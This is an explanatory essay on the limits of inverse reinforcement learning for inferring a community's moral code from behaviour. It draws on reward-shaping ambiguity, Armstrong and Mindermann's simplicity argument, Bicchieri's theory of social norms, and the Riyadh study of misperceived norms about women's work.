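When actions have later consequences, the zero point can shift separately in each state. Suppose Ben can promise Ana a fish or decline. If he promises, he later keeps the promise or breaks it, and the episode ends. There are three states: no promise, promise outstanding, and end. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two reward functions fit Ben's conduct equally well:

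| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to promise | 0 | 0 |
| Make the promise | 0 | 1.8 |
| Keep it | 2 | 0 |
| Break it | 0 | −2 |

Promising and then keeping the promise earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the first reward and 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 under the second. Promising and then breaking it earns 0 under the first and 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 under the second. Every course of action earns the same total under both rewards, so the same plan is best under both. Under either reward, the exponential model also predicts that Ben makes the promise 87% of the time and, once he has made it, keeps it 88% of the time.

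The second reward comes from the first by *potential-based shaping*. We choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with 0 for the end, and set

$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Here $\Phi$ is 2 while a promise is outstanding and 0 otherwise. Whatever Ben gains on entering that state, he loses on leaving it. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment.

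Shaping is therefore harmless if we only want to predict Ben's conduct in the same village, but it matters a great deal if we want to make claims about morals. Under the first reward, keeping a promise is good and breaking one is neutral, as if keeping it were a kindness. Under the second, keeping a promise is neutral and breaking one is bad, as if keeping it were a duty. Most moral codes distinguish kindnesses from duties, and we can't tell from Ben's behaviour which of the two his village considers promise-keeping to be.

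Cao and colleagues worked out how large this ambiguity is in the exponential model. If $\pi$ is the observed policy, $\lambda$ the amount of randomness in people's choices and $T$ the probability of each next state, we can pick any function $v$ of the state and calculate a reward that produces exactly that policy:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

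With 100 states and 3 actions in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves one free number for every state. A program still returns a single reward function, but the program's design, not the data, determines which of the equivalent ones it returns.

Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can also give different predictions in new circumstances. Suppose Ana is leaving for good, so Ben will have no chance to keep or break a promise to her. If we transfer the reward for making a promise, the prediction is that he will make this empty promise 50% of the time under the first function and 86% under the second. We could apply the shaping formula again to make the two agree, but only if we already knew which reward was right for this new kind of promise.

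Uncertain results create a similar ambiguity. Ana sometimes leaves food at a neighbour's door, and someone sees her half the times she does. The act may be worth 1 to her either way, or it may be worth 3 if someone sees her and −1 if nobody does. The average is 1 in both cases, so both rewards predict that she leaves food 73% of the time. If she moves to a village where nobody would see her, the first reward still predicts 73%, but the second predicts 27%.

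Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. Wherever outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, the learned reward may take any average value. They note that the result relies on rewards being able to depend on outcomes. We could avoid the ambiguity by assuming that only the act matters, but that would mean assuming Ana doesn't care about being seen.

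### How carefully people choose

Members of A share in 30% of encounters and members of B in 10%, which gave rewards for sharing of −0.85 and −2.20. Those figures assume that both communities choose equally carefully. A more general formula includes a number $\beta$ for how consistently people choose the better option:

$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{1 + e^{\beta r}}$$

At $\beta = 0$, people choose at random. When $\beta$ is large, they almost always choose what they prefer. The rate of sharing determines only the product $\beta r$. If $\beta$ is 1 in B but 0.386 in A, the reward for sharing is −2.20 in both places, and people in A share more often only because they choose more randomly. If $\beta$ is instead 0.2 in A, the reward there is −4.24. People in A would then dislike sharing almost twice as much as people in B, even though they share three times as often.

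To compare the communities, suppose we also watch people choose between a small meal and a large one for themselves, and 73% take the large one in A and 90% in B. The extra food is then worth about 1.0 in A and 2.2 in B, in the same units as before. The reward lost by sharing is therefore about 0.85 times the value of the extra food in A and equal to it in B, which makes the communities look much more alike. $\beta$ cancels out of this comparison if people choose as carefully when sharing as when picking their own meal.

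The reward for sharing has been negative so far, but a different kind of carelessness can make it positive. Suppose people in A notice the other person's hunger in only 40% of encounters and keep their food by default in the rest. If they share 75% of the time when they notice, they share in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of all encounters, and the reward for sharing is ln(0.75/0.25) = +1.10. The same reward fits B if people there notice in 13% of encounters. Both communities would then value sharing equally and prefer it to keeping.

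If people's attention and care stay the same, these explanations make the same prediction, so a traffic engineer or a game designer need not choose between them. The choice does matter for a claim about a culture's morals, because one explanation attributes the difference to values and the other to attention.

Assumptions about patience matter as well. Suppose Ana gives Ben a meal in 30% of encounters. It costs her 2 units of reward, and she expects a favour worth 3 units in ten days. If $m$ is the value she places on sharing itself, then

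$$m - 2 + 3\gamma^{10} = -0.85 .$$

With a daily discount factor of 0.95, $m$ is −0.64, so Ana seems to dislike sharing and do it only for the favour. With a factor of 0.90, $m$ is +0.11, so she seems to like it slightly. An analyst who slightly misjudges her patience can therefore get the sign of her moral attitude wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluded that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This shows only that such errors are possible, and typical errors may be smaller. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse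 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments in which better models of behaviour reduced the errors.

Skalse and Abate also list ways the standard models are unrealistic. Most assume that people discount the future by a constant factor and are indifferent to risk. But behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and often care about risk. We could add such findings to the model one by one, but Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be free of error.

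### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst cannot learn people's values and their mistakes together by choosing the simplest combination that fits their behaviour. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the *planner* $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair fits the person if $p(R)$ is the policy we observe.

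Without any restriction on the planner, every reward function fits every policy. Suppose Carl always shares with relatives and never with strangers. Three strange pairs explain this perfectly:

- Carl values nothing, and his planner produces this conduct whatever the reward.
- Carl gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
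- Carl gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he does, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

It seems natural to reject these as contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and by this measure the contrived pairs do very well. The argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate Carl's policy with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
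2. Given the policy, a few short instructions are enough to build each of the strange pairs.
3. Each strange pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Carl's behaviour fits the sensible explanation that he values his family and usually acts on his values, but it also fits the explanation that he hates his family and usually acts against his values. The two explanations are about equally simple, because a short instruction is enough to reverse both the planner and the reward.

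Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list are short. Without this assumption, one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and every alternative is enormously long. Ordinary programming languages satisfy the assumption, and designing a language to favour the right answer would require knowing the answer. Including the program's running time in the measure doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores the reward needs no extra time.

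A more doubtful premise is that the true explanation is much more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. Every pair has to include the intricate biases in human behaviour, because they are already part of the policy. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. For the conjecture to hold, the true explanation must also contain information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about this, including a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

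Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity may not help much. The shortest description of Carl's policy could well include his real values, because values summarise conduct efficiently, but it needn't make clear which part is the reward and which is the planner. The mirror-image explanation also doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The result is a strong objection to the hope that simplicity alone could reveal people's values, but a weaker one to IRL with modest assumptions. If we assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, we rule out the interpretation in which Carl hates his family. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they specify what counts as approximately rational and can't come from observation alone. The two researchers think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what others want.

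However, "more often than not" would also exclude the people in A who like sharing but usually fail to notice that someone is hungry. To recover a moral code, we need to know which omissions are oversights and which reflect people's values. If cultures disagree about which are which, an analyst who applies one culture's view of mistakes to another may mistake the second culture's values for errors, or the reverse.

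Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the mind. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely combination can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she will win, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he will. Her action fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would still have to trust that the variables meant what their names suggested. For a person, we would need to know what the activity in her brain represents.

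### When two values recommend the same act

A vector reward adds another ambiguity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on a simulated road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 road segments. Their simulated drivers cared about sustainability (less fuel), comfort (fewer fast roads) and efficiency (less time), and always took the best route for their weights. The program learned what each value meant almost perfectly, then tried to recover the weights from the drivers' routes. These are four of the ten cases:

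| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly in every case, apart from ties. Yet in the first row, they give sustainability about 15% of the total weight, even though the driver cares nothing about it. In a study of a culture's environmental values, the same error would lead us to report a value the culture doesn't hold.

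Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to correlation between the values. Cars use less fuel on the faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too, and the program can move weight from one to the other without changing the route. For example, one of the true drivers in the first and last rows ignores sustainability and the other gives all three values equal weight, but their average scores over 1,000 simulated trips differed by no more than 0.002 on any value.

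The percentages in the last column refer to randomly chosen pairs of trips, many of them poor routes that the drivers would never take. In the first row, the learned weights ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly. These errors would be harmless until a flood or roadworks left only poor routes open.

The program recovered the weights almost exactly in the firefighter simulation, where the two values, professionalism and proximity, often conflicted. As the weight moved from proximity to professionalism, the average score for professionalism rose from 4.26 to 4.89 and that for proximity fell from 3.51 to 2.91. Each change in the weights therefore visibly changed the firefighters' behaviour.

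Correlation probably explains only part of the difference. The drivers always took the best route, so small changes in their weights often didn't change their routes. The firefighters chose with some randomness, following the exponential model, so even a small change in a weight changed how often they took each action. If the drivers had chosen the same way, unlimited data would have separated the weights unless the values were perfectly correlated. The program also had only two weights to find for each firefighter. With 1,200 states and 7 actions, a reward function without that restriction would have had 1,200 free numbers, by Cao and colleagues' count.

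Suppose the people of a fishing village split a catch equally with their crew 80% of the time, and doing so is both loyal and fair. The weights on loyalty and fairness must then add up to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Loyalty could account for all of it, or fairness could, or any mixture of the two. These weightings all give the same predictions about splitting the catch, so recording more catches can't distinguish between them.

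The split between loyalty and fairness makes a large difference when a crew member cheats a stranger and the others must take sides. If only loyalty matters, they side with their crewmate 80% of the time, and if only fairness matters, 20%. Their choices in such a conflict therefore let us work out the two weights. If they side with the crewmate 60% of the time, the weight on loyalty minus the weight on fairness is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Since the weights sum to 1.39, they are about 0.90 for loyalty and 0.49 for fairness.

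The estimates are still imprecise when conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 recorded encounters involve a conflict, the standard error of each weight is about 0.15, so the weight on fairness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If half of them do, the standard error falls to 0.07. Researchers can arrange conflicts in an experiment. In the cooking game, for example, a partner on the easier side could ask for onions too, which would separate kindness from fairness.

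### Watching people in different circumstances

Changing the environment can also resolve the ambiguity about promises. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from how we write down rewards, such as their scale or an added constant, and they consider it superficial. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations, and we can remove it by observing the same person in well-chosen environments.

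If a researcher could choose any environment, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states would add a roughly fixed number. Amin and Singh also designed a method for researchers with less freedom, which picks the available environment that rules out the most reward functions. Choosing environments is realistic for a computer game, but for real promises we can mostly only wait for circumstances to change.

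Cao and colleagues proved that, in the exponential model, people's choices in two environments can determine their reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in both. The environments must differ enough, either in what actions lead to or in how people discount the future, for the choices to separate immediate reward from the value of what follows. If the environments barely differ enough, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

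Differences in patience can therefore help tell reward functions apart. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the case where two people act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors. Suppose Dan has the same reward as Ben but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If keeping a promise is good and breaking one is neutral, the benefit comes later, so Dan should make promises only 74% of the time. If making a promise is pleasant and breaking one is bad, he should make them 87% of the time, like Ben. Both men would keep their promises equally often.

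This works only if we know how patient Ben and Dan are and they share the same reward. Both conditions are hard to meet with people. Someone may be impatient because he is poor, and poverty may also change what a fish is worth to him. Comparing a village before and after a famine raises the same difficulty, because the famine might change the moral code as well as the circumstances. Following the same people through brief, ordinary changes is safer, though their circumstances vary less.

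Observing people in varied environments also can't fix a wrong theory of how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that their problem remains however many situations we observe, because a planner can specify a different mistake for each one.

### Asking questions, or reporting a range

Asking people questions can settle some of what their behaviour leaves open. Skalse and colleagues considered a person who compares short sequences of events, including a single action and no action at all. If the answers follow the exponential model and the level of randomness is known, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, ruling out even rewards that differ only by shaping. For example, we could ask villagers whether breaking a promise is worse than nothing happening. If breaking one is neutral, they should be evenly divided. If it has a reward of −2, 88% should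 say it is worse. We could therefore learn by asking whether something is a duty or a kindness, even though years of watching Ben could not tell us.

Slightly inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. If everyone says that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, we learn only the order. If 88% say so, the model converts the percentage into a difference of 2. But this conversion depends on the exact form of the randomness, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the other 12% answered carefully and simply disagreed, the 2 would measure how much the villagers agree, not how much better any of them thinks it is to keep a promise.

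Skalse and colleagues also proved that two sources of data are better than one if each can rule out reward functions that the other can't. More data from the same source won't rule out those extra reward functions. They found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so asking about unfamiliar situations may be more useful than asking more questions about familiar ones.

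Another option is to report every reward function that fits. For the village that splits its catch equally, the weights on loyalty and fairness add up to 1.39 and neither is negative. We could then predict with confidence that crews will keep splitting the catch 80% of the time. In the case of the cheated stranger, we could say only that villagers will side with their crewmate between 20% and 80% of the time. This wide range shows us which question we most need to investigate, which we couldn't see from a single pair of weights.

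The range also depends on what we assume. If everyone in A pays attention and usually does what they prefer, the reward for sharing is negative, whatever the level of care. If they may fail to notice that someone is hungry, the reward could be positive or negative, and we would need to find out what they notice to tell which.

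## What a culture holds right, and how far conduct shows it

Even if an analyst settled every ambiguity described so far and knew exactly which reward function the people of a fishing village act on, that function might not be their moral code. People also act on motives other than morality, and sometimes they all follow a rule that few of them believe in. To judge how far conduct can reveal a moral code, we first need to know what would count as finding one.

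### What makes a code moral

Bernard and Joshua Gert distinguish two senses of "morality" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions, even if no society has ever endorsed it. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that some society, group or individual actually endorses. Inverse reinforcement learning could at best find a descriptive morality, and such a code can be cruel. Gert and Gert note that a society may value loyalty so highly that it sees nothing immoral in a loyal act that badly harms innocent outsiders.

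Groups also endorse many rules that aren't moral. Law has written rules, set penalties and officials who apply them. Religion guides conduct but also includes stories about the past, often to justify what it requires. Customs and tastes produce regular behaviour too. In an invented village, everyone pays the harbour fee, paints their boat blue, eats eel on Sundays and stays out of the lagoon. A program observing the villagers detects four regularities of the same kind, though perhaps only the last is moral.

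According to Gert and Gert, a guide to conduct isn't a person's morality if that person would prefer others not to follow it. This excludes much of what a reward function contains. A fisherman who secretly empties his neighbours' traps finds doing so rewarding, but he doesn't want them to empty his. To apply this test, an analyst has to know how people want others to act, and recordings of their own acts rarely show that.

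The psychologist Elliot Turiel designed a test to separate moral rules from conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how it works. A researcher tells a child about a misdeed, such as pushing someone off a swing, and asks four things:

1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the head teacher allowed it?
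3. Would it be wrong in another school, or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

Turiel counts a judgment as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong whatever the authorities say and wherever it happens. He expected children to justify such judgments by pointing to harm, injustice or someone's rights. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues tried the test on clear examples, contrasting acts such as hitting and stealing with acts such as chewing gum in class. Most children gave the expected answers by age four, and often earlier.

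Turiel's questions are about circumstances that haven't occurred, so we can't answer them from ordinary recordings. We could learn something if the village elder lifted the ban on the lagoon and people still stayed out. But they might stay out because they had fished elsewhere all their lives.

The test has also met serious criticism. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's definition doesn't suit non-Western cultures, where people treat a much wider range of acts as moral violations. In an abstract for Canal-U's recorded lecture *The definition of morality*, the philosopher Stephen Stich says growing evidence contradicts the generalisations behind the test, and he suspects that people may have no coherent concept of a moral rule. Turiel's findings are solid for the clear examples he chose, but they don't show that the same answers go together for every rule in every culture.

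An analyst can keep the questions without accepting the definition. For each rule, the analyst could report whether people think it depends on authority, whether they think it applies elsewhere, and what reasons they give. *The Definition of Morality* cites a similar proposal by the psychologist Audun Dahl, who argues that researchers must say clearly what they mean by "moral" but needn't find the one correct definition.

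### Four facts about one rule

Consider the rule "share your catch with anyone who has none". A recovered code might describe any of these facts about it:

- how often members of the group share
- how many of them approve of sharing
- how many people each member thinks approve of it (a *normative expectation*)
- whether they praise those who share or punish those who don't

The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), combines several of these facts in her definition of a *social norm*. She starts with a rule $R$, a population $P$ and a type of situation $S$ in which people's interests conflict but they can all gain by cooperating. $R$ is a social norm in $P$ if there is a sufficiently large subset $P_{cf} \subseteq P$ whose every member $i$ meets two conditions:

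1. *Contingency*: $i$ knows that $R$ exists and that it applies to situations of type $S$.
2. *Conditional preference*: $i$ prefers to conform to $R$ in such situations, provided that (a) holds and either (b) or (b′) holds:
   - (a) *Empirical expectations*: $i$ thinks that enough members of $P$ follow $R$ in these situations.
   - (b) *Normative expectations*: $i$ thinks that enough members of $P$ expect $i$ to follow it too.
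   - (b′) *Normative expectations with sanctions*: $i$ thinks that enough members of $P$ not only expect this but also want it, and may reward or punish $i$ accordingly.

The population *follows* the norm if the members of a large enough subset $P_f \subseteq P_{cf}$ believe that (a) and either (b) or (b′) are met, and therefore prefer to conform.

A norm can thus exist even when nobody follows it. Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a village would share their catch if they thought that at least 60 people shared and expected them to share too. If everyone believes that only 40 people do, none of the 80 shares. If a rumour then persuades them that 65 do, all 80 share. An IRL program would infer that the villagers' values had changed, when only their beliefs about one another had.

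We can write a conditional preference as a reward for conforming:

$$r(\text{conform}) = -c + k\,E\,N$$

Here $c$ is how much the person loses by conforming, $k$ is how strongly the norm motivates them, $E$ is 1 if they think enough others conform and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is 1 if they think enough others expect them to conform and 0 otherwise. If $E$ and $N$ are always 1 in the recordings, we can learn only the difference $k - c$ from the data. If they vary, the program still needs data on when they do, and it can't observe people's beliefs. Some economic models already include part of this dependence on beliefs. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, note that certain theories of fairness let a person's motives depend on what they believe others will do.

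Conduct can even hide a norm that strongly affects it. Bicchieri describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them. Their norms required them to share food with anyone they met and to repay help. To avoid these duties, they hunted alone and in secret, and mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help. A program trained on recordings of the Ik might learn that they like solitude and working in the dark. It would find almost no examples of sharing, although the duty to share explains much of what they did.

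Prohibitions are also hard to infer from behaviour. If nobody in a village stares at strangers, there may be a rule against it, or people may have no wish to stare. Bicchieri argues that we can't tell which without finding out what people believe and expect. She adds that an account of norms based only on behaviour couldn't distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth.

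### Saudi men's views on women's work

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) measured three of these four facts in one group of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of about 30, all from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered questions anonymously on their phones, including whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others in their session had agreed, and the closest guess in each session won a $20 gift card.

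| Fact | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Wives who worked outside the home at the time, as husbands later reported | 8% |
| What each man approves | Agrees that women should be allowed to work outside the home | 87% |
| What each man thinks others approve | Average guess at the share of others who agreed | 63% |

72% of the men underestimated support in their own session. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, meaning that most people privately hold one opinion but believe most others hold the opposite. The researchers suggest that men who support women working might keep their wives at home because they fear other men's disapproval. They didn't measure the fourth fact, how often men actually criticise or shun a husband whose wife works.

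The low figure for conduct doesn't show that disapproval keeps women at home. About 65% of the men said their wives had jobs, mostly done from home, and some women may prefer such work. The statement was also about permission, and thinking an act is permissible doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Conduct is therefore a particularly poor guide to the permissions in a moral code.

An experiment gave better evidence about causes. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men how many people in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who received the information, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who did not (P = 0.017). Among men who had underestimated support, the rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5%, while the rest showed no significant change. The difference between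 these two effects was not itself statistically significant, so the evidence that only the first group responded is weaker than it looks.

Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone. Among the informed men, 16.2% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. The figures for job interviews were 5.8% and 1.1%. For employment outside the home, they were 9.4% and 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these figures come from the husbands' reports.

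The researchers had assigned the men at random, and most of them supported women's work from the start, so the information mainly changed their beliefs about other men. But if we fitted a reward function to the choice between the gift card and the job service, the reward for signing up would be ln(0.235/0.765) = −1.18 for the uninformed men and ln(0.320/0.680) = −0.75 for the informed ones, which would make it look as if the informed men valued women's work more. The researchers didn't ask for the men's opinions again, so the information may also have persuaded a few opponents, but the estimated effect was the same among the men who had already been in favour.

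To check whether the men were just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country and used a *list experiment* with half of them. Some people see a list of policies and report only how many they support, while others see the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the first group supported 2.1 policies on average and the second 2.9, about 80% would have to support the added statement, but nobody would have revealed their own view of it. The actual estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

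Women's choices also depended on perceived approval. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing the same work in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls. Among women the company had told about the 82% figure, the share was 15 percentage points higher.

A later survey at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that students underestimate support for women's employment. It found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. The misperception is therefore well established for the general question, but capturing a culture's whole view of working women would require several questions.

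A moral code, in the sense used here, consists of standards that a group both puts forward and accepts. In Riyadh, the standard that men accepted on women's work seems to have differed from the one put forward. Most men privately accepted that women may work outside the home, but many acted as though their neighbours put forward a stricter rule.

### From conduct to code

The hope that IRL could learn a moral code rests on an argument with four premises:

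1. People's conduct reflects a reward function.
2. Part of that reward function is moral.
3. An analyst can separate the moral part from self-interest, habit and fear of sanctions.
4. The moral part is what the group accepts as right.

**People's conduct reflects a reward function.** One difficulty in inferring what people hold right from their conduct is *weakness of will*, acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Clara believes she should visit her sick father every evening, but she goes only two evenings in seven. The inferred reward for visiting is ln(2/5) = −0.92, as if she would rather not go. She mostly stays home when she is tired. A program given data on when she was tired would infer that she values her father less on those evenings, although she believes she should visit him then too.

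A modeller can still defend the first premise by defining reward as whatever number makes Clara's conduct worth choosing. The premise is then true almost by definition, but we can no longer infer from the reward what she thinks is right.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) similarly objected that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He distinguished two reasons for helping others. Someone who tries to stop another person's torture acts from *sympathy* if hearing about it makes them feel sick and they want to end their own distress, and from *commitment* if it doesn't make them worse off but they think it is wrong. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, observes that commitment challenges the standard theory of rational choice more than sympathy does. Sympathy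 fits that theory fairly easily, because a sympathetic person's own welfare improves when the other person's does.

Commitment is less of a problem for IRL than for economics, because a reward doesn't have to represent the agent's welfare. Sen's more damaging point, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes, is that people may compromise between several aims when they choose, and their own welfare need not be the only aim. A reward function fitted to choices records the compromise. Sen proposed representing morality by ranking whole sets of preferences instead of single acts. Clara may rank the preferences of a daughter who visits every evening above her own. We could learn this by talking to her, but not from the record of her visits.

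**Part of the reward function is moral.** Conduct that looks moral may have no moral motive. In Bicchieri's example of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard game about cooperation, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 4 and the other 0. A player who cares only about money will defect if the game is played only once.

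Now suppose there is a probability $p$ of another round after each one, and each player will cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Someone who cooperates throughout expects $3/(1-p)$ in total. Someone who defects at once gets 4 and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-p} \ge 4 + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which holds whenever $p$ is at least one third. In a village where people are almost certain to meet again, two entirely selfish neighbours could therefore treat each other well for life. Their behaviour would be more informative if one of them were about to leave.

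People probably act on moral motives at least sometimes. Bicchieri cites evidence that they sometimes obey norms without any obvious incentive, even when they aren't personally committed to what the norm stands for. The second premise is plausible for most groups, but an analyst can't assume it holds for a particular kind of act.

**An analyst can separate the moral part.** Some motives lead to the same choices in every situation that the recordings contain. Bicchieri compares how people with different motives would rank the outcomes of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A benevolent person enjoys treating others well, while a norm follower cooperates because others do and expect it:

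| Outcome | Self-interested | Benevolent | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| Both defect | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

The self-interested person always defects. The benevolent person and the norm follower both cooperate with someone who cooperates and defect against someone who defects. They differ only in that the benevolent person would rather be cheated than cheat.

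No choice in this game can reveal that difference. Suppose the benevolent person values mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 2, being cheated at 1 and cheating a cooperator at 0. Subtracting 1.5 from the two outcomes in which the other player defects lowers mutual defection to 0.5 and being cheated to −0.5, which gives the norm follower's ranking. But this doesn't change what the person should do, however likely the other player is to cooperate, because the other player's defection lowers the value of either act by the same 1.5.

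To tell benevolence from norm-following, we would need to observe people in different situations. Bicchieri suggests that benevolence weakens with social distance, and that benevolent people may cooperate less in a large anonymous crowd, where one person's act hardly affects anyone. A norm follower would cooperate as much as before. We could also change what people expect of one another, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh.

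Habit is also difficult to separate from norm-following because, as Bicchieri argues, people often follow norms automatically, including important ones about fairness and returning favours. A villager who shares her catch without thinking may be acting from habit and following a norm at the same time. She might not discover that her willingness depends on others until she finds out they have stopped sharing. Recordings from a stable village contain no such change, so they would not reveal this dependence.

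Hypocrisy makes the result depend on which recordings the program learns from. A fisherman may condemn anyone who enters the lagoon and fish there himself at night. From daytime recordings, the program would learn that he avoids the lagoon, and from night-time ones that he likes it. Bicchieri notes that a norm about private behaviour can keep its public support while many people break it in secret, because others see only the support. These people follow the norm in public because they fear sanctions, and break it in private because they don't.

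**The moral part is what the group accepts as right.** Even sincere motives separate from self-interest may not reflect what the group believes. Bicchieri gives the example of women who wear a veil although they dislike it and don't believe women ought to. Each thinks most people regard it as her religious duty. If the women don't know how many others feel the same, each may take the others' veils as proof of devotion. Everyone then follows the rule, and nothing in the recordings shows that most of them reject it.

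Bicchieri also separates social norms from moral rules. People follow a social norm only if others follow it or expect them to, but they may keep a moral rule whatever others do. The choices in Riyadh were conditional in this way, since they changed when the men learned what others thought. In the cooking game, participants similarly shared about twice as much after a partner had helped them. An analyst who finds such a dependence has learned something about a group's norms, but shouldn't assume its members would defend the conduct as right.

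When the only data are recordings of ordinary life, the third premise is the weakest of the four, because the recordings often contain nothing that would distinguish between the motives. The fourth premise can fail even when an analyst has identified the motives correctly.

If all four premises were true, the conclusion would still be a description. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers on morality often move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. We can discover that a village regards the lagoon as forbidden, but we can't conclude from this that people ought to stay out of it, or that a robot working there should treat the rule as binding. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that psychologists sometimes make this mistake. After showing that a judgment is moral and not merely conventional, some write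 as though they had shown it to be true.

### Treating norms as a separate cause

One reply to the third premise is to build the separation into the model, as Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan did in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Their simulated agents assume that everyone pursues their own desires but that most also follow a shared set of rules. Each agent then infers from others' behaviour which rules are likely to be in force.

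Inferring a norm from conduct depends mostly on the assumption that norms are shared. Suppose ten fishermen have different tastes and boats, and each would have a 20% chance of avoiding the lagoon all year if he followed only his own wishes. The probability that all ten would avoid it is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If the village had a rule against fishing there that each man obeyed with a probability of 90%, the probability would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Even if we had given such a rule only a 1% chance beforehand, seeing all ten men avoid the lagoon would raise the odds in its favour to about 34,000 to 1.

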